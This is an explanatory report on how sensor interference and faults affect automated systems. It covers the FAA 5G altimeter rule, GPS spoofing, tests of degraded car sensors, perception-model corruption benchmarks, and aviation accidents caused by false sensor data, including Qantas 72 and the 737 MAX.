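The FAA estimates that the rule will cost $4.82 billion to $7.13 billion for civil aircraft, assuming $80,000 to $120,000 for each aeroplane altimeter and $40,000 for each helicopter altimeter. The military expects to spend another $3 billion to $4 billion. Because the FAA could not estimate how many crashes the rule will prevent, it calculated a break-even point. If each life is valued at $14.2 million, the rule would have to prevent 339 to 502 deaths, about as many as one large airliner crash could cause. Adding the military cost raises the break-even point to roughly 550 to 780 deaths.

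The winners of the 5G auction will pay for much of the work on civil radio altimeter upgrades through rebates, which the FCC proposed in October (Ryan, 2026, *FCC Proposes Rebates for Radio Altimeter Upgrades*). Foreign airlines don't qualify, and the International Air Transport Association is suing the FCC over their exclusion (Neenan, 2026, *International Airlines Seek Rebates for Gear Upgrades Tied to FCC Auction Rules*).

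### What commenters objected to

CTIA, the US wireless industry's trade group, considered the FAA's assumptions too cautious. It proposed assuming a horizontal distance of 300 feet from a base station instead of 35, which would cut the assumed signal by a factor of about 73. The FAA replied that its heliport guidance allows buildings or antennas as close as 45 feet from the centre of the pad, and that a terrain warning has to work when an aircraft is somewhere it shouldn't be. These are strong reasons to assume the shorter distance for helicopters and terrain warnings, though few airliners will ever pass so close to a base station.

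CTIA also argued that several base stations rarely share a tower. It submitted data from a tower management company's survey of nearly 12,500 sites, in which more than 88% had one station and only one tower had three. But the FAA's own records listed more than 230 places with three transmitters, and the agency reduced its allowance for combined leakage by only 1 decibel, from 6 to 5.

The underlying disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. Broadband Breakfast's *FAA Rules could Hinder Upper C-band Use, Mobile Industry Fears* (2026) quotes aviation groups as saying that many critical systems must not fail catastrophically more than once in a billion flight hours. An analysis of typical conditions can't show that a system meets that standard, so the FAA used the worst case that the FCC's limits allow. The wireless companies lost little in the end, because the FCC adopted the maximum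 power and tower height that CTIA had said both industries accepted.

Pilots and manufacturers wanted the mask to cover heights above 500 feet too, because the ground echo is weaker there and the altimeter tolerates less interference. The Air Line Pilots Association added that an automation error can begin high up and become apparent only near the ground. The FAA answered that masts may not exceed 450 feet, so 5G signals also weaken as an aircraft climbs. This answer does not address other sources of interference.

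The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asked the FAA to wait until tests of a new industry standard were complete, and warned that airlines might otherwise have to replace altimeters twice. The FAA refused because the manufacturers doing the tests supported the mask and a delay would endanger the 2030 deadline. In a late test, Honeywell found the limit for 4.17 to 4.18 gigahertz, where no 5G will operate, hard to meet, and the FAA relaxed it by 6 decibels.

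The two industries also disagreed about timing. In March 2026, CTIA wanted priority aircraft finished by 2029, while aviation groups proposed mid-2032, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Wireless, Aviation Industries Still Disagree on Some Proposed Upper C-band Rules* (2026). The aviation side later accepted the end of 2030 if operators received rebates.

### Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

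A satellite-navigation receiver, such as one for the US Global Positioning System (GPS), also measures delays. For each satellite *i* it calculates an apparent distance

*ρ*ᵢ = |**x** − **s**ᵢ| + *cb*,

where **x** is the receiver's position, **s**ᵢ is the satellite's position and *b* is the error of the receiver's clock. Three coordinates and a clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. An error of one microsecond in a single delay changes that apparent distance by 300 metres.

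Navigation satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, and their signals arrive even weaker than the faintest altimeter echo. Jamming overwhelms these signals with noise. The receiver usually loses its position and reports the loss, although its position may become inaccurate first. Spoofing replaces the signals with counterfeits. If the false delays are consistent with one another, the receiver can still solve its equations, but it gets the wrong position and may report it with high confidence.

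Interference of this kind is common near conflict zones. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden told the International Civil Aviation Organization that it affected nearly 123,000 flights in their region in the first four months of 2025, or about 1,000 a day. These flights were not necessarily in danger, because most flights can continue safely using other navigation aids.

A false position can spread through an aircraft's systems. The navigation computer passes it to the map display and the autopilot, which may steer off the route while the display shows the aircraft on it. The aircraft also broadcasts its position, so controllers and nearby aircraft can see it in the wrong place. Satellite signals also set clocks, and a false time can disrupt data links. Inertial navigation tracks movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers and receives no radio signals, but many aircraft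 use GPS to correct its slow drift. The error can therefore enter the inertial position and remain after the spoofing stops.

A false GPS position can be worse for an aircraft's terrain warning system than no position. The system's look-ahead function compares the GPS position with a stored map of the ground. The FAA notes that when GPS is unavailable, pilots still get the basic warnings, which use the radio altimeter. When GPS is false, the look-ahead function may keep working but use the wrong part of the map. It can then give an urgent warning about a mountain when the aircraft is over the sea, or no early warning when the aircraft is approaching a real mountain. The basic warnings can still alert pilots to rising ground, but they come later and work only if the altimeter is right.

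### What immunity tests leave out

Before selling equipment, manufacturers test how well it withstands radio energy. For aircraft equipment, the usual standard is DO-160 from RTCA, a US aviation standards body. ISO 11452 covers electronic components for road vehicles. Under both, engineers can place a device in a shielded chamber, expose it to a radio field and step through the frequencies while they watch its output. They can also clamp a coil around its cables and inject current into them, which tests the effect of interference that enters through the wiring.

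DO-160 tests are good at finding weak shielding and poorly protected circuits, but they reveal much less about how a receiver handles signals that arrive through its antenna. The receiver's own performance standard is mainly responsible for that, and the standard for altimeters didn't cover strong signals on nearby frequencies. An altimeter could therefore pass its DO-160 tests and still give a false height near a 5G mast.

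The tests also typically apply one frequency at a time, with simple standard signals, so they can miss the new frequencies that two strong signals create together. The tested units are usually new, whereas a car or aircraft in service may have corroded connectors and worn cable shields. A camera can also pass if its picture stays within a set tolerance, even if the remaining disturbance is enough to make an object detector miss a pedestrian.

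Such tests do not cover spoofing. Counterfeit satellite signals have the right frequency, format and strength, so a receiver that calculates a false position from them is working as designed.

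## How much does performance fall in controlled tests?

Immunity tests mostly examine new equipment, but sensors age along with their cars, and the average car on US roads was 12.1 years old in 2021. Stowe and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute tested how years of wear, dirt and poor repairs might affect sensors. The same layer of material disabled emergency braking in one car but had no effect on it in another.

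### Worn and dirty sensors on a test track

The team mounted two cameras, five radars and four lidars on the roof of a Chevrolet Impala and tracked a second Impala, using satellite navigation to record its true position. The test car either closed in on the moving target and then fell back, or weaved towards the parked target. The team put acrylic sheets in front of the cameras and lidars and plastic panels in front of the radars, with three levels of each kind of damage or dirt. For example, they applied 3, 6 or 12 coats of shellac, a varnish, and used 1, 5 or 10 passes of sandblasting to imitate heavy pitting.

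Heavy sandblasting cut the number of points that the most expensive lidar recorded on the target, 13 metres away, from 2,050 to 62. Silicone sealant, a stand-in for tree sap, did less harm. On a solid-state lidar, the thinnest layer left 428 of 495 points, the middle one 454 and the thickest 303. The study also gives a clean count of 666 for that lidar at the same distance, so differences as small as the drops to 428 and 454 may mean nothing.

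Most films did not change the maximum range at which one camera's built-in software detected vehicles. With shellac, however, the camera never detected the target car in three of the four driving tests, at any of the three strengths. Thin sealant also shortened the detection range at higher speed. Both materials distort the image more than the others do. Even three coats of shellac were too many, so the tests can't show how thin the film must be for the camera to work.

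The materials changed the strength of the radar echoes much more than the measured position of the target. Body filler, two kinds of epoxy and spruce needles significantly reduced the number of points that a short-range 77-gigahertz radar recorded within 45 metres. On average, most materials did not significantly affect two 24-gigahertz radars, possibly because their software had already filtered the raw data into objects. One of those two failed to track the parked car during fast weaving even with no material in front of the radar.

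Some measures improved. One 24-gigahertz radar recorded more returns, with less position error, through a thick layer of body filler than through a thin one. Stowe and colleagues suspect that the filler removed weak reflections and left only the strongest, which came from the target. This would help on an empty test track with one large metal object, but on a street the weak reflections could include a pedestrian's.

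Another reason the results for the lidars and some radars are probably optimistic is that the researchers used the target's known position to pick out the points that belonged to it. A car in traffic doesn't have that information.

### From shutdown to no effect

The team then put the same materials on three production cars that had a camera and a radar. For the braking tests, they covered the radar, left the camera clear, and drove at 40 km/h towards a soft dummy car. Cars 2 and 3 warned the driver and braked in all 15 conditions. Car 1 was tested in 14 conditions and failed in six.

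| Material over Car 1's radar | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoxy | Braked | Braked | Braked |
| Blacktop (asphalt) | Braked | Failed | Failed |
| Steel-reinforced epoxy | Failed | Failed | Not run |
| Body filler with mesh | Braked | Braked | Failed |
| Spruce needles | Braked | Braked | Failed |

The warning and the braking always worked together or failed together, so Car 1 apparently either detected the dummy or missed it completely. Such complete misses were hard to predict from the modest position errors in the roof-rack tests. Stowe and colleagues suggest that Car 1's software may rely on echo strength, which the materials changed a lot, while the other cars' software may not. All three cars also combined radar with a camera, and a camera with a clear view can make up for a weak radar signal if the software allows it. Adaptive cruise control, which follows the car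 in front, kept working on all three cars in every condition, perhaps because it has longer to find its target than emergency braking does.

Several manufacturers told the researchers that they disable a driver-assistance feature if a health check shows degraded performance, because the driver remains responsible for the car. A feature that shuts down when a sensor is dirty may therefore be working as intended.

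Car 1's self-diagnostics were slow. In a repeat test with the thickest steel-reinforced epoxy, the car made about three runs over roughly 15 minutes before it displayed an error. It then showed that cruise control was unavailable and warned that emergency braking was off. Removing the panel and restarting the car restored both functions. Until the warning appeared, a driver would have had no working emergency braking and no way of knowing it. Car 3 displayed warnings even though it braked in every run, while Car 2 never displayed any.

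To test lane keeping, the team covered the cameras of Cars 1 and 3 and drove at 56 km/h. Green tint, shellac and sandblasting reduced performance the most. But Car 1 missed the dashed yellow line on the left about 60% of the time even with a clear camera, so it provides a poor baseline for comparison. On Car 3, the thickest shellac caused fewer errors than the thinner layers, perhaps because it contained fewer air bubbles. The team made only one run per condition, so the difference could also be due to chance.

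### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, added "robustness layers" to its crash-avoidance tests in 2026. These vary the standard scenarios, for example with darkness, roadside clutter or a target car at a different angle. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, by Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, measures how the variations affect one automotive camera and one radar. The team included a Euro NCAP employee.

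In darkness, the camera clearly performed worse, detecting the target car less often and misjudging its distance and speed more. Turning the target car to a different heading also lowered the camera's detection rate between 100 and 150 metres. The radar's performance barely changed. In the crossing scenario, neither sensor detected the other car early enough for the team to judge any effect, because both sensors faced forwards and the camera had a narrow field of view.

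Perez and colleagues conclude that carmakers can mostly meet the new requirements by tuning the control software, without buying more accurate sensors. The evidence for this is thin because the track study left out rain, fog, dirt and ice, which Perez and colleagues expect to have a significant effect. The study omitted these conditions because Euro NCAP assesses them mainly with data from public roads.

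### How a corruption benchmark works

Track tests are slow and expensive, so researchers who want to compare dozens of models usually damage existing recordings with software instead. These corruption benchmarks are based on the design of ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and compression, to a standard set of photographs at five strengths. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports that ResNet-18, a small standard network, labels 69.2% of the clean photographs correctly but only 32.9% of the damaged ones.

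Later benchmarks did the same with driving data. KITTI-C and nuScenes-C damage camera images and lidar scans from the KITTI and nuScenes datasets. nuScenes-R focuses on hardware failures, such as dark cameras or a lidar missing most of its beams. *OmniLiDAR* (2026) describes Robo3D as covering only lidar, with weather, outside disturbances and internal failures. MultiCorrupt has ten kinds of damage for systems that combine cameras and lidar.

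*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) simulates bad weather and darkness with simple changes to camera images and lidar data. Fog alters the image, deletes lidar points according to their distance and weakens the rest. Rain deletes points at random and shifts others slightly. Snow also adds false points. Night darkens the images and leaves the lidar data unchanged.

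The strengths of simulated weather don't always correspond to measurable conditions. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a driving benchmark for vision-language models, simulates fog with grey masks of 10%, 30% and 50% for camera images and values of 0.005, 0.02 and 0.06 for lidar. If the lidar values are extinction coefficients per metre, as their size suggests, they correspond to visibilities of about 600, 150 and 50 metres. The grey percentages have no equivalent visibility, so the simulated fog may differ between the camera and the lidar in the same test.

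### Working out a robustness score

Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, tested a camera-and-lidar detector called Focals Conv-F on KITTI-C. Its average precision for cars, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 85.92 on clean data. Averaged over 20 kinds of damage at five strengths, it was 73.65. The relative corruption error is the share of the clean score that the detector loses:

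100 × (1 − 73.65 / 85.92) ≈ 14.3%.

That average hides how much the detector lost in simulated weather. Its score fell 60% in snow, to 34.6, 51% in rain, to 42.0, and 48% in fog, to 45.1. Crosstalk from other lidars lowered its score by only a tenth of a point. Adding more kinds of harmless damage to the benchmark would make the same detector look more robust.

A relative score can also make the worse system look better. MVX-Net, an older detector in the same study, had a relative error of 14.1%, slightly lower than that of Focals Conv-F. But MVX-Net scored 78.6 on clean data, so its average score on damaged data was about 67.5, roughly 6 points below that of Focals Conv-F. Thai and colleagues therefore report the clean score next to the relative one.

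### How far current detectors fall

The next table gives results from Zhang and colleagues for three detectors on nuScenes. Each cell shows the mean average precision, out of 100, at the mildest and the most severe of five strengths.

| Condition | Camera only (DETR3D) | Lidar only (CenterPoint) | Both (BEVFusion-MIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.3 | 56.3 | 66.9 |
| Fog | 31.0 to 17.1 | 49.4 to 34.7 | 65.6 to 50.0 |
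| Rain | 29.8 to 14.9 | 53.9 to 36.7 | 65.5 to 37.4 |
| Snow | 11.4 to 0.0 | 54.7 to 1.3 | 59.4 to 0.5 |
| Strong sun | 32.1 to 18.7 | 56.7 to 54.3 | 65.2 to 56.3 |
| Night | 21.5 to 2.0 | 56.3 to 56.3 | 63.7 to 62.1 |

Mild weather other than snow lowers the combined detector's score only slightly. Severe rain cuts it by almost half, and severe snow cuts it to nearly zero. Hardware failures can lower it just as much. The detector scored 41.2 with only four lidar beams left and 56.2 with all six cameras dark. With the lidar gone, it scored 0.0, even though every camera was working.

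Some of these numbers follow from how the tests simulate each condition. The lidar detector loses nothing at night because the simulation doesn't change its data, which is physically reasonable. The snow results are harder to believe. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, lidar software could still locate a car accurately in real heavy snow. That is easier than finding every object around the car, but the drop to nearly zero in simulated snow suggests that the most severe setting goes well beyond ordinary snowfall.

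### Ten sensor failures outside driving

Many sensors output a single number at a time, and they fail differently from cameras. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) introduces MuViS-C, a benchmark for virtual sensors, which are models that estimate something hard to measure from other readings. Its nine datasets include heart rate from a wristband, air pollution, battery charge, tyre temperature, the sideways speed of racing cars and readings from a chemical plant.

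MuViS-C has ten failure modes: a constant offset, noise, wrong scaling, scaling that changes over time, two kinds of drift, random spikes, two kinds of clipping, and a sensor stuck at one value. The severity *s* runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Each reading *x* is in standard deviations from its average, and three of the failures are

offset: *x* + 3*s*;

linear drift: *x* + 3*s* × (elapsed fraction of the window);

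stuck sensor: 3*s*, whatever *x* is.

If a thermometer's readings have a standard deviation of 4 °C, an offset at half severity adds 1.5 × 4 = 6 °C. The shifted reading may still be a plausible temperature, so a simple range check could accept it.

Brandt and colleagues divide each model's average error under all these failures by its error on clean data. A ratio of 1 means no loss of accuracy. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had a ratio of 1.28 across the datasets. ModernTCN, a neural network, was the most accurate model on clean data but also the most fragile, with a ratio of 2.11. On the battery data, its error grew ninefold. In the simulated chemical plant, most models lost less than 1%.

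A model whose error rises sharply under sensor failures can still be the best choice. ModernTCN's heart-rate error more than doubled, to an average of 5.3 beats per minute, but the next-best model's average was 9.7. Selecting for the smallest relative increase in error would have led to a less accurate model.

Every model had at least one combination of sensor, failure and severity at which it did worse than a "naive" predictor, which ignores the sensors and always gives the average from the training data. This often happened at the lowest severity, 0.05. An offset of that severity is a tiny disturbance, but a stuck sensor gives no information at any severity. Stuck sensors were the most damaging failure on average, nearly doubling the error.

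Knowing which sensor has failed helps a lot. When Brandt's team replaced the faulty sensor's reading with that sensor's average, a model trained with randomly missing sensors had errors only 3.4% above normal. This method requires a reliable failure detector, which the benchmark doesn't provide.

### Does simulated weather predict real weather?

Real bad-weather recordings with labels are scarce. Foggy Driving, a well-known test set, has 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) relied mainly on simulated data from KITTI-C and added 442 real fog samples as a check. Test results therefore depend heavily on the quality of the simulations.

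Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They used models that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same clear-weather pictures. They scored each model on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at medium strength and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Then they calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly.

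| Simulated damage | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the average is a reliable proxy, with exceptions for single conditions. Those exceptions are serious, because simulated scores account for 58% of the variation in real scores for the average but only 12% for fog, based on the squared correlations. The brightness result is less surprising, because that corruption makes pictures lighter.

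Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. A corruption can evidently be a good predictor without resembling the weather, probably because some models handle any kind of damage better than others do. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the loss. If every model lost 10 points in simulated snow and 30 in real snow, the correlation between the two sets of scores would be perfect, but the simulation would underestimate the real loss by 20 points.

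Newer models show the same problem. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed models damaged videos and asked questions such as whether the car had stopped for a red light. With simulated damage, all 23 open-weight models scored 7.8 to 11.4 percentage points lower than on the clean versions. The team also collected 572 clips of driving in real rain, snow, fog and darkness. MiniCPM-V 4.5 did better than Cosmos-Reason2, a model of the same size, in all four simulated conditions but worse in all four real ones.

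This reversal is weaker evidence against simulation than it looks, because the simulated and real clips came from different collections and had different questions. Cosmos-Reason2 may have been better suited to the real set. A cleaner test would show the same street in simulated and real weather and ask the same questions.

GRAPE-Bench also shows that a model with a higher overall score can make more basic errors. Each video has an easy, a medium and a hard question, and the easy ones tend to matter more for safety. In simulated snow, GLM-4.1V-Thinking answered more questions correctly overall than VideoLLaMA3 (56% against 52%), but fewer of the easy ones (58% against 62%).

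Training experiments suggest that simulated snow reproduces some of the effects of real snow. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), training with simulated snow made a lidar detector more accurate in snow, especially when combined with real snow scans. Adding only the real scans to clear-weather data also greatly improved accuracy.

A compromise is to change the physical scene instead of the image file. For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) took 202,000 photographs of images under varied lighting and camera settings, so the damage passed through a real lens and image sensor. Existing methods for recognising unfamiliar input performed poorly on these pictures. The approach is much better for testing the effects of light and exposure than those of a blizzard.

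### One fault at a time

Most benchmarks apply one kind of damage at a time. *TESTNAV* (2026) points out that ImageNet-C therefore can't show how different kinds interact. MuViS-C breaks only one sensor per test. But a car on a winter night may face darkness, spray, a salty windscreen and a slush-covered radar at the same time.

When *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) damaged several kinds of input to multimodal models together, performance fell by less, on average, than the sum of the losses from damaging each one separately. The difference was 0.9 to 22.6 percentage points, depending on the combination. For Gemini 3 Flash, none of the 29 combinations reduced performance as much as the worst single fault, which was deleting words from the text.

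Part of this is arithmetic. If a model scores 70% and two faults each lower its score by 40 points, together they can't lower it by 80. The tasks also involved answering questions, where losing one piece of evidence may already leave the model guessing, so losing a second changes little.

The opposite happens when either of two sensors can do the job alone. Suppose a car brakes for a pedestrian if either its camera or its radar detects them. Blocking only one sensor doesn't affect braking, but blocking both causes a collision. Adding up the two single-fault results would predict no loss.

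Some newer test sets include faults that affect more than one sensor at once. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) tests systems that map the road from camera and lidar data against 13 kinds of damage, nine of which affect both sensors. In the Virginia Tech braking tests, however, the camera was always clear. Cars 2 and 3 braked every time with a dirty radar, but nobody has shown that they would brake with both a dirty radar and a dirty windscreen.

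## What happens when aircraft automation acts on false sensor data?

The best-documented accidents of this kind involved airliners with conventional automation, in which engineers wrote every rule by hand, rather than learned AI. They are useful here because flight recorders stored the sensor readings, the computers' commands and the pilots' inputs. Investigators could therefore trace how a false reading led to the outcome, which is rarely possible with track tests and benchmarks.

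### Turkish Airlines 1951: a height of minus 8 feet

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam at about 2,000 feet when its left radio altimeter gave a height of −8 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, then reduced thrust as if the aircraft were about to land, according to the official summary of the investigation (Dutch Safety Board, 2010).

The autothrottle's "retard flare" mode cuts power to idle just before touchdown. It engages when the flaps are set for landing and the radio altimeter reads below 27 feet. A false reading of −8 feet met the height condition, and the altimeter had not marked it as invalid. The investigators never established a definite cause for the error.

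The right altimeter was working. According to the accident archive BAAA, the right autopilot used it and kept following the radio beam that leads down to the runway. But the autothrottle took its height readings from the left altimeter whichever autopilot was in use, and would have switched to the right one only if the left had flagged its own data as bad. With the engines idling, the autopilot could stay on the beam only by raising the nose, which slowed the aircraft.

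The crew knew that the left altimeter had been malfunctioning, but not that the autothrottle depended on it. According to Dekker's human-factors report on the accident (2023), the cockpit had no warning light or failure flag for the altimeter, and no indication unique to the retard flare mode. Idle power didn't look wrong either. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, air traffic control had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway, so the pilots expected low power while they lost the extra height.

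The timeline in AeroSafety World (2010) shows how long the pilots had to notice. The throttles went to idle shortly after 10:24. At 10:25:23, the speed dropped below the selected 144 knots, and 24 seconds later, at 460 feet, the control column began to shake to warn of a stall (a sudden loss of lift when the wing meets the air too steeply). The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the autothrottle was still engaged and pulled them back. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing nine people and injuring 120.

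The investigators also faulted the crew for not abandoning the approach at 1,000 feet, even though the aircraft was not yet stable. Abandoning it would probably have prevented the crash, but the autothrottle would still have depended on one altimeter.

### Air France 447: the computers rejected the data and the crew lost control

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 as it cruised over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, according to the 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau.

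An airspeed probe, or pitot tube, faces forward and measures the pressure of the oncoming air. The aircraft's computers subtract the pressure of the still air outside and calculate the speed, at low speeds roughly as

*v* = √(2Δ*p* / *ρ*),

where Δ*p* is the pressure difference and *ρ* the density of the air. On the captain's display, the speed fell from about 275 knots to 60. By this formula, the probe had lost about 95% of its pressure difference.

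The Airbus A330 had three probes, but the same ice crystals affected all of them within seconds. The flight control computers compare the three airspeed readings and reject them if they disagree too much or drop too suddenly. When they rejected the readings on this flight, the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. The false readings lasted about a minute at most.

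The automation had therefore detected bad data and stopped using it. The crew then had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, with unreliable airspeed readings and a series of warnings. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, although the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

The stall was harder to recognise because the stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. Below that speed, the computers treated readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing, as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

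### Qantas 72: two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On Qantas flight 72, false data got through a filter that Airbus had designed to stop it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), covers the accident in unusual detail.

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data inertial reference units began to send brief false values, or spikes. These units process measurements such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack for the other computers. The faulty unit had probably combined the value of one measurement with the label of another, so an altitude, for example, could be labelled as an angle. It marked its inertial data as invalid but sent its air data, including the angle of attack, as valid. The true angle of attack was about 2.3°, but the spikes read 50.6°.

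The flight control computers read the three angles 25 times per second and applied two checks:

- If one angle differed from the median of the three by more than a set threshold for over a second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- If angle 1 or angle 2 differed too much from the median, even briefly, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds and ignored new readings of both.

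Outside those 1.2 seconds, the computers used the average of angles 1 and 2 and limited how quickly it could change. The weakness was that when the hold ended, the computers took one new average without limiting the change or comparing the three angles, and then returned to normal operation.

The table gives a timeline of the first pitch-down. The recorder didn't capture the exact timing of the spikes, so those times come from an Airbus simulation that reproduced the recorded elevator movement.

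| Time after first spike | Angle 1 | Response of the filter | Angle used for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | Averages angles 1 and 2 | 2.3° |
| 0 s | 50.6° | Starts the 1.2-second hold | 2.3° |
| Before 1 s | 2.3° | Keeps unit 1, because the spike was too short to reject | 2.3° |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° (second spike) | Accepts the new average, (50.6 + 2.3)/2 | 26° |
| About 1.6 s | 2.3° | Lets the average fall only gradually | Falling from 26° |
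| About 3 s | 2.3° | Average drops below the level that triggers a nose-down command | Still falling |

The limit on rapid changes normally keeps spikes out, but it prolonged the error once the system had accepted the false value. The nose-down command continued for about 1.8 seconds, although the second spike lasted only about 0.4 seconds after the hold ended.

The filter handled most other faults well. It would reject a sensor that stayed at a wrong value for one second. If a sensor spiked, the filter would hold the previous value and ignore further spikes during the hold. A false value could get through only if another spike was present when the hold ended.

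A rough calculation shows why that was so unlikely with a healthy unit. If half-second spikes arrive at random once every ten hours, the chance that one is present when a hold ends is 0.5 seconds in 36,000, or 1 in 72,000. If they arrive every 30 seconds, it is 1 in 60. Airbus knew that many flights had angle-of-attack spikes, but in its experience any one flight had very few.

In response to a supposed angle of 26°, two functions commanded the nose down. Stall protection moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose, by 4°. A function that counters a nose-up tendency at high speed added 6°. The captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but for about two seconds it had no effect. The aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling, and at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured,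 12 of them seriously.

The crew received warnings for two minutes before the dive, but none indicated a problem with the flight controls. The autopilot had disconnected, stall and overspeed alarms came and went, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings were fluctuating. The first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so the captain flew by those, but the flight control computers kept using data from the faulty unit. A second, milder dive followed 2 minutes and 41 seconds after the first.

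### How the Qantas filter passed its safety review

Airbus originally gave the A330 and its sister model, the A340, the smaller A320's angle-of-attack filter, which had no 1.2-second hold. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, the two sensors on the right side of the fuselage temporarily gave wrong readings and overrode the correct one on the left. Airbus added the hold while fixing that problem. It chose 1.2 seconds because that was the longest the aircraft could safely rely on an old value during a rapid manoeuvre.

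In its safety assessment, Airbus had identified the danger of a nose-down command that the crew couldn't counteract. It found only one way for false angle-of-attack data to cause such a command, the simultaneous failure of two units, and calculated the probability of this as less than one in a billion flight hours.

The extra computers didn't help. Each of the three main flight control computers had two channels, with software written by separate teams, but both teams worked from the same specification and so programmed the same flaw. After the first dive, the outputs of the first computer's two channels differed slightly because they had sampled the angles at different moments. Control of the elevators then passed to the next computer, which had the same filter.

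The accident was the only known case in 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 per 100 million hours. This is within the regulators' limit of one per 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure, but about 36 times Airbus's target of one per billion hours. A rate based on one event is very uncertain. The "hazardous" classification seems fair, because the functions that caused the dive were restricted or unavailable close to the ground.

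Airbus redesigned the filter. The maker of the reference unit agreed to improve the unit's self-tests, which could not detect this kind of error in the air data. The ATSB could not establish what triggered the spikes. It judged a software bug, a hardware fault and electromagnetic interference all unlikely, and had too little evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip.

### The 737 MAX: one sensor and a command that repeated

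The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added this function because the aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how it handled at high angles of attack. When the angle was too high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

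On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 21° too high. Indonesia's transport safety committee concluded in its 2019 final report that a repair shop had miscalibrated it. Each MCAS command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5°. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches if the reading was still high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

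The crew had a stall warning from take-off and saw conflicting speeds and altitudes, but their manuals didn't describe MCAS. The day before, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. They turned off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely, so pilots could survive the fault if they found the right switches in time.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Soon after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to about 75° while the right one read about 15°. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault, while the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) considered a bird strike more likely. This crew did turn off the electric motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots couldn't turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. After they switched the motor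 back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing assumed pilots would recognise a false MCAS command and start to correct it within about three seconds, so it did not classify the failure as potentially catastrophic. That classification would have required much stronger protection against a single faulty sensor.

The redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does nothing if they differ by 5.5° or more. They differed by about 21° and 59° in the two crashes, so the new system would not have acted in either. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the column.

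### JetBlue 1230: radiation, software or both?

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark as JetBlue flight 1230 suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the NTSB account republished by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website. The crew diverted to Tampa.

The dive lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened while control was switching between two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation bureau (BEA). These computers move the control surfaces on commands from the pilots or the autopilot. No investigator has reported a faulty sensor, and if Airbus's explanation is right, the false data arose inside a computer.

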